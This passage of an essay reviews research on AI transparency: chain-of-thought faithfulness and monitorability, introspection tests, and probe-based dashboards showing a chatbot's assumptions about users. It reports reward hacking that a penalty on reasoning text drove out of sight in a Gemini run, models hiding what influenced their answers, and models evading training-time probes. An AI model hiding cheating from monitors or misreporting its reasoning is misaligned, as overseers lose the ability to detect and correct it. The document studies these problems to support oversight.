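Some researchers think that hint tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and warns that searching the reasoning for mentions of the hint can mislead, because it may mention a hint that had no influence. If a student overhears that the answer is B and then finds a valid proof of B, her proof is sound even if she doesn't mention the tip. But in the hint experiments the hint was wrong, so any argument for it must contain a mistake. A user who knows the subject could find the mistake without learning about the hint.

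Reasoning text is most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. For example, a model that can't multiply two long numbers in a single pass through its layers has to write down partial results, which then become part of the computation. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' reasoning to include a reason for omitting an obvious name, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudo-scientific groups. The insertions changed the answers, but the models did not disclose this. The original reasoning is better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards.

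This also makes reasoning text useful to companies. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend searching it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. They warn that companies may lose this opportunity. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the warning. It finds that better base models and some design changes help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what their reasoning contains. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This may already have begun. In September 2026, safety researchers observed that OpenAI's Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin,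 *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026).

A user who reads "the user seems to be a beginner" in the model's reasoning learns something useful and can correct the model if it is wrong. But she learns almost nothing from reasoning that doesn't mention her age or gender, because the model can use a guess about them without writing it down.

### A penalty on the reasoning itself

A company that shows users a model's reasoning text will want that text to look good. Google accidentally rewarded this in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's reasoning text. Reward hacking means getting a high grade without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

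Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which hacking-related vocabulary became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Meanwhile, the features typical of hacked solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the text would have wrongly thought that the model was cheating much less.

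Suppose the first batch of solutions contained 100 hacks, and hacks became more common at the same rate as those features. By the end, each batch would contain 126. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The penalty would have removed many of the words that reveal cheating and made cheating more common.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the same report's finding that talk about hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the text caused the change, though we can't tell from one small run how large the effect would be in another model. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

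A company that wants readable reasoning can have a second model rewrite it, which preserves the original so that an auditor can compare the two. If the company instead trains the model itself to write reasoning that readers like, the original may lose the passages an auditor would look for. Training on user ratings could have the same effect, because users who see strange or unflattering reasoning may give the reply a thumbs-down. A company that trained on those ratings would repeat Google's mistake on a larger scale. Companies that show raw reasoning should therefore keep users' reactions to it out of training.

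A model may not need such training to produce presentable reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control their reasoning text, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist.

### Who shows the reasoning, and why others don't

DeepSeek showed all users R1's full reasoning text, and the feature became very popular. OpenAI had given users of o1, its first reasoning model, only a summary, and had given developers nothing, although developers paid for every token of the hidden text. Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, written when o3 was OpenAI's leading model, reports that OpenAI had begun to give developers summaries after a verification process. At that time, Anthropic had the most open policy of the large American companies and showed the full text.

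Anthropic has since switched to offering only summaries, as Google and OpenAI do for their leading models. Young still collected the full text from open-weight models made by nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. So most people who can see a model's reasoning most fully are not using the leading chatbots.

OpenAI hid the reasoning text mainly for safety and competitive reasons, according to Asimov Addendum. It wanted to leave the reasoning unmoderated so that it could look for bad intentions there, which meant that the text might contain unsafe material. It feared that publishing the text would create pressure to clean it up during training, and that the model would then learn to stop writing such things down. The competitive concern was distillation, in which other companies train a smaller model on the reasoning of a larger one. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this to create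 R1. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it also cited the user experience, and most readers do find a long, repetitive draft hard to read.

The safety argument is stronger than it was in 2024 because the Gemini run shows that pressure on reasoning text can make it less informative. But the argument is only against training on the text, so a company could still publish it, though it would have to accept that users would share embarrassing screenshots. The worry about distillation is a good reason not to give millions of people the full text, but a weak reason to withhold it from a few auditors under contract. To keep the output readable, a company could show the summary by default and put the full text behind a button.

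Asimov Addendum therefore proposes graded access. Businesses that use AI for critical work would get the full reasoning, safety researchers would get enough data to test whether the reasoning predicts bad outputs, and regulators could audit how high-risk systems reach decisions. Ordinary users could keep their summaries. Graded access would also give outsiders a way to check whether a summary matches the full text, which the newsletter notes they now lack.

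An auditor with access to both the full reasoning and its summary could use a hint test to check the summary. The auditor would plant hints, find the cases where the reasoning acknowledges them, and count how many of those acknowledgements the summary keeps. If the reasoning acknowledges 70% of influential hints and the summary keeps 80% of those acknowledgements, users would learn of 56% of the influential hints. A company could publish this figure for its summaries without revealing any of the reasoning.

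### Visible reasoning and trust

Even faithful reasoning can make it hard for a reader to find an error or see how much the error matters. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes the reasoning the model wrote from the form in which users see it, which may be a list of steps, a tree or a graph.

The main danger is that users trust the answer more whether or not it is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment using difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Some participants saw only the model's answer, while others also saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Both additions significantly increased false trust, meaning trust in wrong answers. People who saw the reasoning recognized correct answers well but were poor at detecting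 incorrect ones. Two-sided ("dual") explanations worked better, and people who saw them judged both correct and incorrect answers fairly accurately.

The participants who saw the reasoning nevertheless had one of the highest rates of appropriate trust. This can happen even if the reasoning makes people more trusting without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose people accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones without the reasoning, and 90% and 60% with it. If the model is right 90 times out of 100, they judge 69 answers correctly without the reasoning and 85 with it. If the model is right only half the time, they judge 65 correctly in both cases. Seeing the reasoning raises their score when the model is usually right, but it also leads them to accept more of the model's errors.

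The tone of a model's reasoning also affects how carefully people check it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people reasoning about moral scenarios from models that interpret images. The researchers had altered some of it by leaving things out, adding contradictions or inventing details. People tended to trust the reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion, even when it was flawed. They scrutinized confident-sounding text less but reported about the same level of trust, so a company that only asked users how much they trusted the reasoning would have missed this effect.

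A better test is what people do with the reasoning. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares ordinary reasoning from Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning written to help users check it. The experiment measures the share of answers that people correctly classify as right or wrong, and the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after their feedback. Anyone who builds a reasoning panel could collect both measures, and should report separately how many wrong answers people catch, because people can classify most answers correctly and still miss the wrong ones.

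### Asking the model what is going on inside

A user can also ask the model about its internal state instead of reading its reasoning, but a self-report such as "I have been assuming that you are a student" may only be a good guess from the conversation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore requires that a self-report not only be accurate but also change when the state changes. The model must not be inferring the state from what it has already written. It must also have registered the state in some way before putting it into words, so a sudden tendency to say "bread" would not count as awareness of a thought about bread.

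To test this, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, put known concepts into the activations of Claude models. To inject the concept of bread, for example, he took the activations for "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average activations for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

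Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. Without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Even when it named the right word, it also described what the thought felt like, which nobody can verify.

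These figures come from a prompt that explained the experiment. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 the more natural question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" It answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only two of the 50 replies after an injection showed signs of real awareness. Ordinary users would ask this kind of question, and they could learn very little from a yes.

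Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model can be wrong about its own intentions. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. When he asked about it, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. The model's answer therefore depended on its internal state, but Lindsey had altered that state, and the model gave a false account of why the word was in its reply.

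Two further studies tested open-weight models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) covers 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 3 27B and traces how the model detects an injection. Some features respond to the injection and suppress other features that would lead the model to answer no.

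| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals weakened | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The models were much better at detecting that something had happened than at identifying it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without access to its content, and then guess what it was. They compare this with a well-known theory in psychology that people often make up the reasons for their own behaviour. A user wants to know what the chatbot has assumed about her, but a chatbot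 that can detect only that something is odd would have to make up the answer.

The models also agreed to some absurd suggestions. Under the same kind of injection, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the settings Lederman and Mahowald consider most reliable, it answered yes more often to the real question, about injections into itself, than to any of these. At many other settings, it was just as likely to report an injection when they asked about a different model. The low false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

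The last two rows of the table show the same model before and after researchers removed the direction in its activations that leads it to refuse requests. They did this because they suspected that training had taught it to deny having internal states. The model then detected nearly six times as many injections but also began to give false alarms. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. A chatbot's denial that it has assumed anything about you may therefore reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports that a small trained addition to the activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without increasing false alarms, so future models could become much better at detecting injections.

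A chatbot's reports about itself would have to be very accurate to work as warnings. Suppose something is wrong in 10 of 1,000 conversations, and a chatbot performs like the modified Gemma. It would report a problem in about 6 of those 10 and in about 72 of the other 990, so only about one report in 13 would be correct. The experiments also used strong artificial disturbances, whereas an ordinary assumption about a user's age involves no such disturbance. Lindsey warns that it is unclear how his results carry over to natural conditions.

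Users who suspect that a chatbot has the wrong idea of them can ask their question again in two new chats, describing themselves as a 53-year-old in one and a teenager in the other, and compare the advice. This is better than asking the chatbot about its state because it doesn't depend on the accuracy of the model's description of itself. The comparison won't reveal what the chatbot assumed the first time, but it will show whether age affects the answer.

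## Checking that a reading is true before showing it

A probe's accuracy depends on whose conversations it reads, so a single accuracy figure is a poor reason to show its readings to users. In tests by Chen and colleagues, TalkTuner's gender probe was right 94% of the time. But when a woman in the user study asked what to wear to a party and told the chatbot, "I don't own any dresses," the dashboard showed her as a man with only some schooling.

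### Conversations the probe has not seen

Chen and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the generated conversations and tested them on the other 20%. This held-out test shows whether a probe has merely memorized its training examples. The reading probes scored 94% to 98%, and the control probes, which TalkTuner uses for steering, scored 91% to 96%.

But the same language models had written both parts of the data, following instructions such as "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender," so the words alone might reveal the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested this with a simple classifier that only counts short sequences of words and letters, with no access to the chatbot's activations.

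| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Classifier that sees only the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socio-economic status | 97% | 95% | 96% |

Garg calls the last column the floor, and measures how much of the remaining room a probe fills:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 100%, the gender probe closes (94 − 92)/(100 − 92), or about a quarter, of the gap between floor and ceiling. The education probe scores below its floor. The test was too easy for these accuracies to show whether the model represents its user, since all four reading probes are within the floor's margin of error.

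A harder test is to train the probe on one kind of text and try it on another, where the same verbal clues no longer help. Garg did this with earlier probes for whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons of numbers, the word-counting classifier scored 49% on Spanish–English translations, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 97%. This is much stronger evidence that the activations hold information the wording doesn't reveal. TalkTuner's data would allow a similar test. When Garg trained the word-counting classifier on the conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama, its accuracy for gender fell to 76%, so a good probe could do much better.

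A probe may also perform poorly because its builder chose the wrong labels. In the network that learned Othello from game transcripts, a linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" was about 74% accurate. A method that classified each disc by who had placed it, ignoring all later flips, reached 80%. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99%, against a baseline of 81%. The network did represent the board, but relative to the player about to move.

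### Real users

Chen and colleagues also tested the gender probes on 3,044 Reddit users, giving the model five comments by each. The reading probe scored 85% and the control probe 70%, with women and men weighted equally.

In the user study of TalkTuner, which had 19 participants, the dashboard's guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Over all turns, including early ones when the model had little information, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The probes wrongly classified three of the six women who wrote more than four messages. One of the three had asked for camping ideas and another had said she enjoyed outdoor activities. Chen and colleagues warn that the gap may be due to chance in such a small group, but the mistakes follow a familiar stereotype.

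The 78% is less impressive than it sounds, because a gauge that showed everybody as a female adult with a college education could have scored higher. All 19 participants had a degree, and only two were over 35. If none was over 64, that gauge would have been right about everyone's age and education and about the gender of 11 people, which is about 86% of the time. The study could not show whether the age gauge recognizes a 14-year-old, and a mistake there would matter most. Anyone who tests a gauge should recruit people from every group it can display, and compare its accuracy with that of a gauge that always shows the most common group.

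Probes do worse in larger tests on real conversations. In 2025, probes by Neplenbroek and colleagues reached 100% on scripted introductions, some of which stated the user's attributes outright. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) then tested probes on two open-weight models, using more than 34,000 conversations between people and chatbots, along with details the people had given about themselves. No person's conversations appeared in both the training and the test data. The paper reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a probe misses members of a group or wrongly includes others. Averaged over the groups, the best probes scored around 40, or around 70 when they only had to separate two groups of equal size.

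Most of these conversations probably contained few clues to who the user was. A gauge should read "unknown" when clues are missing, and its builder should check that it does. TalkTuner shows "unknown" at the start of every conversation, but its probes have no class for missing information.

### Information that is present but not used

Even a correct reading may have nothing to do with the reply. A probe shows that someone can extract information from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that later layers may ignore what a probe finds, and that the probe may have detected something that only tends to accompany the state.

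In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers studied trials in which a model had picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates. They trained a probe on the model's last layer to find the right one. It succeeded 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing, which shows that the layer often still held the right answer when the model gave a wrong one.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines models that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the parts of the image that showed the objects changed the answer, although probes could read little from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from these activations, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. A builder who picks the layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore pick one where the information no longer affects the answer.

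Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out what it uses, as Chen and colleagues did in their steering test. With the control probes, GPT-4 matched the two replies to the right groups for 93% of the 30 questions on gender, 97% of those on socio-economic status, and all of those on age and education. With the reading probes, it matched 80% to 93%. Both results are well above the 50% expected from guessing. Stronger steering also had a larger effect. As the researchers made the user more "upper class", the chatbot recommended more expensive cars and New York apartments.

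Steering could also change the facts the chatbot gave. When it was set to treat its user as poor, it said there were no direct flights to Hawaii. GPT-4 judged only which reply suited which group, so a false answer like this could count as a success. A builder should also have someone check the steered replies for accuracy.

Steering shows that a model can respond when someone pushes it hard along a direction, but it is less certain that the direction matters in an ordinary conversation. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers broke down a probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features, then removed some of these features from the model to see whether its behaviour changed. Removing features chosen partly for how active they were changed the behaviour 17.6% of the time. Removing the features that best matched the probe's direction changed it only about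 a third as often. The researchers therefore could not have identified the features the model relied on from the probe's weights alone.

The 2026 work by Neplenbroek and colleagues raises the same doubt about demographic gauges. They took real conversations and added a question at the end, such as what starting salary to ask for. Where the recommended salary differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the most distant groups averaged $360. The gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000, and the topic of conversation was the best predictor of the recommended salary. Recommendations were higher after chats about luxury travel and lower after mentions of a tight budget or a job search. A user who wanted to know why her figure was low would have learned little from a gauge for gender or age, and more from a note such as "This answer may reflect your earlier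 questions about budget travel."

Demographic gauges can still explain some replies when they are wrong about the user. One man in the TalkTuner study saw that the dashboard showed him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The reading seemed to explain the suggestions, and Chen and colleagues saw this several times. They counted such readings as errors because they compared the dashboard with the users' own details. A builder should separately measure how often the gauge is right about the person and how often it predicts the reply. The second measure matters more if the purpose is to explain the system's behaviour.

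### Whether a trait can be measured at all

Nobody can look up a chatbot's true level of sycophancy, so trait directions need a different test. Karny and colleagues had Claude write system prompts that called for a particular level of a trait, then checked whether the scores rose with that level. They report R², the share of the variation in the scores that a straight line accounts for, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

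In the 2025 version, with five levels and 25 prompts per trait, the fit ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It was only 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. A trait that fits this badly should not have a gauge, because the interface displayed all eight traits the same way and users could not tell that the "hallucinatory" segment was much less reliable than the "empathetic" one.

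The 2026 version dropped hallucination, used a larger model, and tested each trait with 100 prompts at ten levels. The fit was at least 0.90 for all six traits. Karny and colleagues chose the layer with the best fit and reported the fit from the same prompts, so the figure is probably a little too high.

A bigger weakness is that the paper compared the gauge with the levels Claude had been told to write into the prompts. As a check, three people, one of them an author of the paper, rated 60 of the 600 prompts on the same ten-point scale. Their ratings differed from the intended level by an average of 0.99 points, with an R² of 0.88, so Claude had mostly followed its instructions. But nobody compared the gauge with ratings of the chatbot's replies, which may not contain the flattery a prompt calls for.

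Another of the researchers' tests suggests that this matters. They simulated conversations with messages designed to bring out each trait. In the ordinary assistant, messages meant to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while those meant to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Perhaps the chatbot didn't flatter the user, or perhaps it did and the gauge missed it, so a low sycophancy reading should not reassure anyone until someone has checked which is true. To check, people could rate a few hundred replies without seeing the gauge, and the researchers could then compare those ratings with its readings.

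### How often a warning is right

A gauge can pass all these tests and still be useless for warning users if the state it detects is rare. Suppose a state occurs in 1 of 200 replies, and the gauge gives a warning for 95% of those replies and 5% of the rest. About 91% of its warnings would then be false.

| Out of 10,000 replies | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| State present (50) | about 48 | about 2 |
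| State absent (9,950) | about 498 | about 9,452 |

Only 48 of the 546 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 11. Someone who reads 20 replies a day would see roughly one alarm a day but a correct one only about every ten days, so most people would soon stop looking at the light. The builder could still truthfully advertise the light as 95% accurate, although a light that never came on would be accurate 99.5% of the time.

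For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5% without the light missing more cases. Raising the score at which the light comes on reduces false alarms, but it also makes the light miss more cases. A second check that confirmed 95% of the correct alarms and rejected 95% of the wrong ones would leave about 45 correct alarms and 25 wrong ones, which would give users good reason to pay attention.

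*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at Google, using probes to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. When a probe's score is very high or very low, the software uses it to classify the prompt. Otherwise, it passes the prompt to a language model. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, although it used the language model in less than a tenth of cases. Google now runs probes informed by this work in Gemini, but to stop misuse rather than to inform users.

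The calculation for the second check assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but the same words may well fool both. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes for harmful requests on harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts. The rate would be lower in ordinary conversations, which contain fewer such prompts, but a user who asks how to kill a process on her computer still shouldn't get a warning. Builders should collect difficult harmless cases for every light. For sycophancy, these would include replies that agree with the user because the user is right.

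### When conditions change

Probes often do worse on text that differs from their training examples. Researchers usually measure a probe's performance with AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the state than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes that separate true from false medical statements. They still worked well on a different writing style, including patients' own questions, and on a different branch of medicine, but their AUROC fell by 0.12 to 0.21 on questions from another collection. A medical chatbot builder who tested only the first two changes could easily have concluded that the probe was safe to use.

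A probe can fail even when the activations contain the information it was trained to detect. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes for whether an answer was correct and found that they performed much worse on new kinds of task, especially those with long answers. New probes trained on those tasks worked well, so the activations contained the information, but in a form that the old probes could not detect.

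Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over all tokens, a few suspicious sentences in a long document hardly affect the result. They had more success with a probe that relies on the highest-scoring tokens. A dashboard for conversations that may last two hours needs testing on conversations that long.

Updating the model can also make a probe's readings wrong. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), researchers trained a probe to distinguish problems whose answer the model could derive from those it could not, with positive scores meaning "derivable". They then trained the model further without changing the probe. In ten of these runs, the probe still ranked the problems well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the underivable problems now had average scores between +2 and +13, compared with +22 to +27 for the derivable ones,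 so the original cut-off of zero would have classified most underivable problems as derivable. A display using that cut-off would have shown users confident but wrong readings, and a company tracking only AUROC would not have noticed. Moving the cut-off would have corrected most of the errors.

Builders don't always have to train a new probe after updating a model. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models developed from each, and the probes remained usable. Builders still need new labelled examples to check whether the probe and its cut-off work on the updated model.

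### Training against a reading

A company that displays a sycophancy gauge has a reason to want low readings. If it trains the model to produce them, the model can learn either to flatter people less or to represent flattery differently. With the invented trait direction used earlier, v = (2, 0, 1), the activation (1, 3, 2) scores 0.8. If training changes the activation to (−1, 5, 2), the dot product is −2 + 0 + 2 = 0, so the score is also 0. The model may still flatter users as much as before, with the information now in the activation's middle number, which doesn't affect the score because the middle number of v is 0.

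Something similar can happen even when nobody displays the probe's readings. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes using probes during training to catch reward hacking. Early versions read either the last token or the average over the whole reply. As replies grew longer, the model easily evaded these probes, and the researchers had to switch to a design that depends less on length. In the small run described in Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety report, an accidental penalty on reasoning text likewise hid cheating instead of reducing it.

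But training a model against a probe doesn't always ruin the probe. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested two ways of training models against a toxicity probe. The probe stayed informative after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, but not after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers don't know why. Using several probes at once helped only slightly. New probes trained afterwards were highly accurate in every case, so even when the old probe failed, the models had not hidden their toxicity from all probes. Researchers can also notice when a toxicity probe stops working, because toxicity is easy to spot in the text itself. They would often lack that check for deception.

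Prasad and colleagues had some success using probes as a reward for factual accuracy, though they note that a reward learned from limited examples can fit those examples in many different ways. Their result is a reason not to ban the practice, but it does not show that the same probe could still give users accurate readings after being used as a reward.

The safest arrangement is to keep displayed readings out of training, even indirectly. If users can see the gauge while rating replies, they will probably mark down those it labels "sycophantic", and training on their ratings would push the model towards low readings. The company could collect training ratings from people who don't see the gauge. After each round of training, it could also fit a new probe on fresh examples and compare it with the one on display. If the new probe detects flattery where the old one doesn't, the company should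 replace the gauge before users rely on it again.

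## What users did when they were shown internal states

In at least three studies, researchers showed ordinary users readings from a chatbot's activations. Each team built its own display, and no independent team appears to have repeated the work.

| Study | Participants | What they saw | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner, 2024 | 19, mostly students and researchers | The model's guesses about the user, with controls to change them | Opinions and comments, and how often the guesses were right |
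| Neural transparency, 2025 | 80 | A preview of the personality of a chatbot they had designed | Trust, confidence and changes to the design |
| Multi-turn study, 2026 | 246 | No readings, a fixed chart of the chatbot's traits, or a chart updated after each message | How closely people's ratings matched the readings |

None of the researchers tested whether a display helped people make better decisions, such as rejecting bad advice.

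### Seeing the chatbot's guesses and changing them

TalkTuner shows a panel beside an ordinary chat window. The panel gives the model's most likely guess about the user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status, each with a bar and a percentage, and users can open a list of the alternatives. Arrows beside each bar let users set a guess to 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its last answer.

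Chen and colleagues gave each participant three versions of a chatbot: plain, with the panel, and with the panel and its controls. Participants used them to choose an outfit for a friend's birthday party, plan a holiday and design an exercise plan, one task per version. They thought aloud as they worked, rated the first and third versions, and gave a short interview at the end.

Some users were surprised that there was anything to see. "I never thought that the chatbot would have a model of you," one said. They would have been unlikely to find out by asking the chatbot. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to guess the user's gender in their test conversations, it declined 88% of the time, although the probe could usually identify it from the model's internal states.

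Participants wanted to keep the display. On a seven-point scale, they rated their desire to see the user model in future at 6.11 on average and their desire to use the controls at 6.00. They were also significantly more willing to use this version again than the plain chatbot. But most participants had a background in science or technology, which made them a receptive audience. Chen and colleagues randomized the order of the tasks but do not report randomizing the order of the versions, so practice or novelty may explain part of the preference.

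Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, often by using the controls to see what the chatbot would tell somebody else. One man had asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives. When he moved the socio-economic status setting towards "low", the chatbot cut the trip to 8 days. Another participant got much shorter answers after changing the education level. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer did not match her own profile.

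Participants discovered the shortened holiday, which Chen and colleagues had not expected. This does not prove that the chatbot gives poorer people shorter holidays, because steering may affect the model more than any real user's messages would. To find out, someone would have to compare the plans the chatbot gives to many people with different incomes. A dashboard could help by letting users report such discoveries to the company with one click.

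Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its guesses about them, trusting it more when the guesses were right. Their trust often fell when they noticed stereotyped answers. It is encouraging that the display could lower trust as well as raise it, but a correct guess about a user's age, for example, is weak evidence that the chatbot's other answers are accurate.

### Discomfort and privacy

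Five participants said the chatbot's guesses about them were uncomfortable to see. Six said the display could be unpleasant, especially when it was wrong. One woman felt "a little offended" at being misunderstood. Another participant noted that correcting a guess can also be unpleasant, because a poor user would have to mark their own status as "low".

Seven participants worried about privacy, and three of them feared that advertisers would use the guesses. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), an account of the project for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, repeats an example from the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. A car dealer's chatbot chats casually with a customer, and by the end it may have a good estimate of how much the customer is ready to spend. The customer would benefit from seeing that estimate, but the dealer has a strong incentive to hide it.

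Much of the discomfort came from the chatbot making guesses about users, rather than from the display of those guesses. The woman who had felt offended said that as long as the chatbot was making guesses about her, she would "rather see it and be able to adjust it." Hiding the panel would have spared her feelings, but the model would still have made the same inferences about her.

TalkTuner covers only four broad attributes. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) studied reactions to much more personal inferences. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users gave a research tool their chat histories, and a language model used these to infer details about their relationships, habits, goals and similar matters. The inferences did not come from ChatGPT's activations, so they show what a model could infer rather than what ChatGPT had inferred. Each participant rated about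 twelve inferences. The participant chose half of them, and the tool chose the other half by picking the most sensitive.

Most participants were more curious than upset, and average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. One woman, whose tool had suggested that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Comfort was 1.74 for conclusions that participants found intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for those they found intrusive but expected. A company might therefore reduce discomfort by explaining what its model tends to infer before showing users its conclusions about them, though Monteiro and colleagues did not test this.

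People disliked the AI's wrong conclusions about them and some of the correct ones. They wanted to correct the wrong ones and, for many of the correct ones they disliked, to restrict who could use them. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used a conclusion to improve its answers, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside apps used it to take actions for the user. A panel that shows only the conclusion doesn't tell users who else will get it, which is what these people cared about most.

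The tool also linked every conclusion to the messages behind it, so users could trace mistakes to their source. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool had treated a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. Probe readings have no such links. A dashboard can show the message at which a reading changed, but users still have to guess which words in it caused the change.

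### A preview that raised trust

In the 2025 study, Karny and colleagues tested a display of the system model. They asked 80 people in the United States to write a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot. Before chatting with it, all the participants predicted how strongly their prompt would bring out eight traits and their opposites, such as empathetic and unempathetic.

About half then saw a preview as a sunburst, a round chart with a wedge for each trait. Wedges for stronger traits extend further from the centre. An inner ring marks desirable traits in green, potentially harmful ones in red and neutral ones in grey. The other participants saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their creation and could go back to rewrite the prompt.

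Pat Pataranutaporn, who leads the group, told MIT News in a *3 Questions* interview (2026) that the researchers chose the design stage "because that is where prevention is possible." He compared the chart to a brain scan that can hint at how a chatbot will behave before it writes anything.

People's predictions differed significantly from the readings for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the readings indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious.

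People's predictions rose and fell with the readings for all 15 traits. They had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more empathy, but their estimates of how much differed from the gauge's readings. Some difference was almost inevitable, because 100% on the gauge means the highest score in the researchers' simulations, and people made their predictions before seeing the gauge. Karny and colleagues say their coarse rating scale may also have made the predictions look more extreme than they were. The result is therefore at least as much evidence of a mismatch between the two scales as of people misjudging chatbots.

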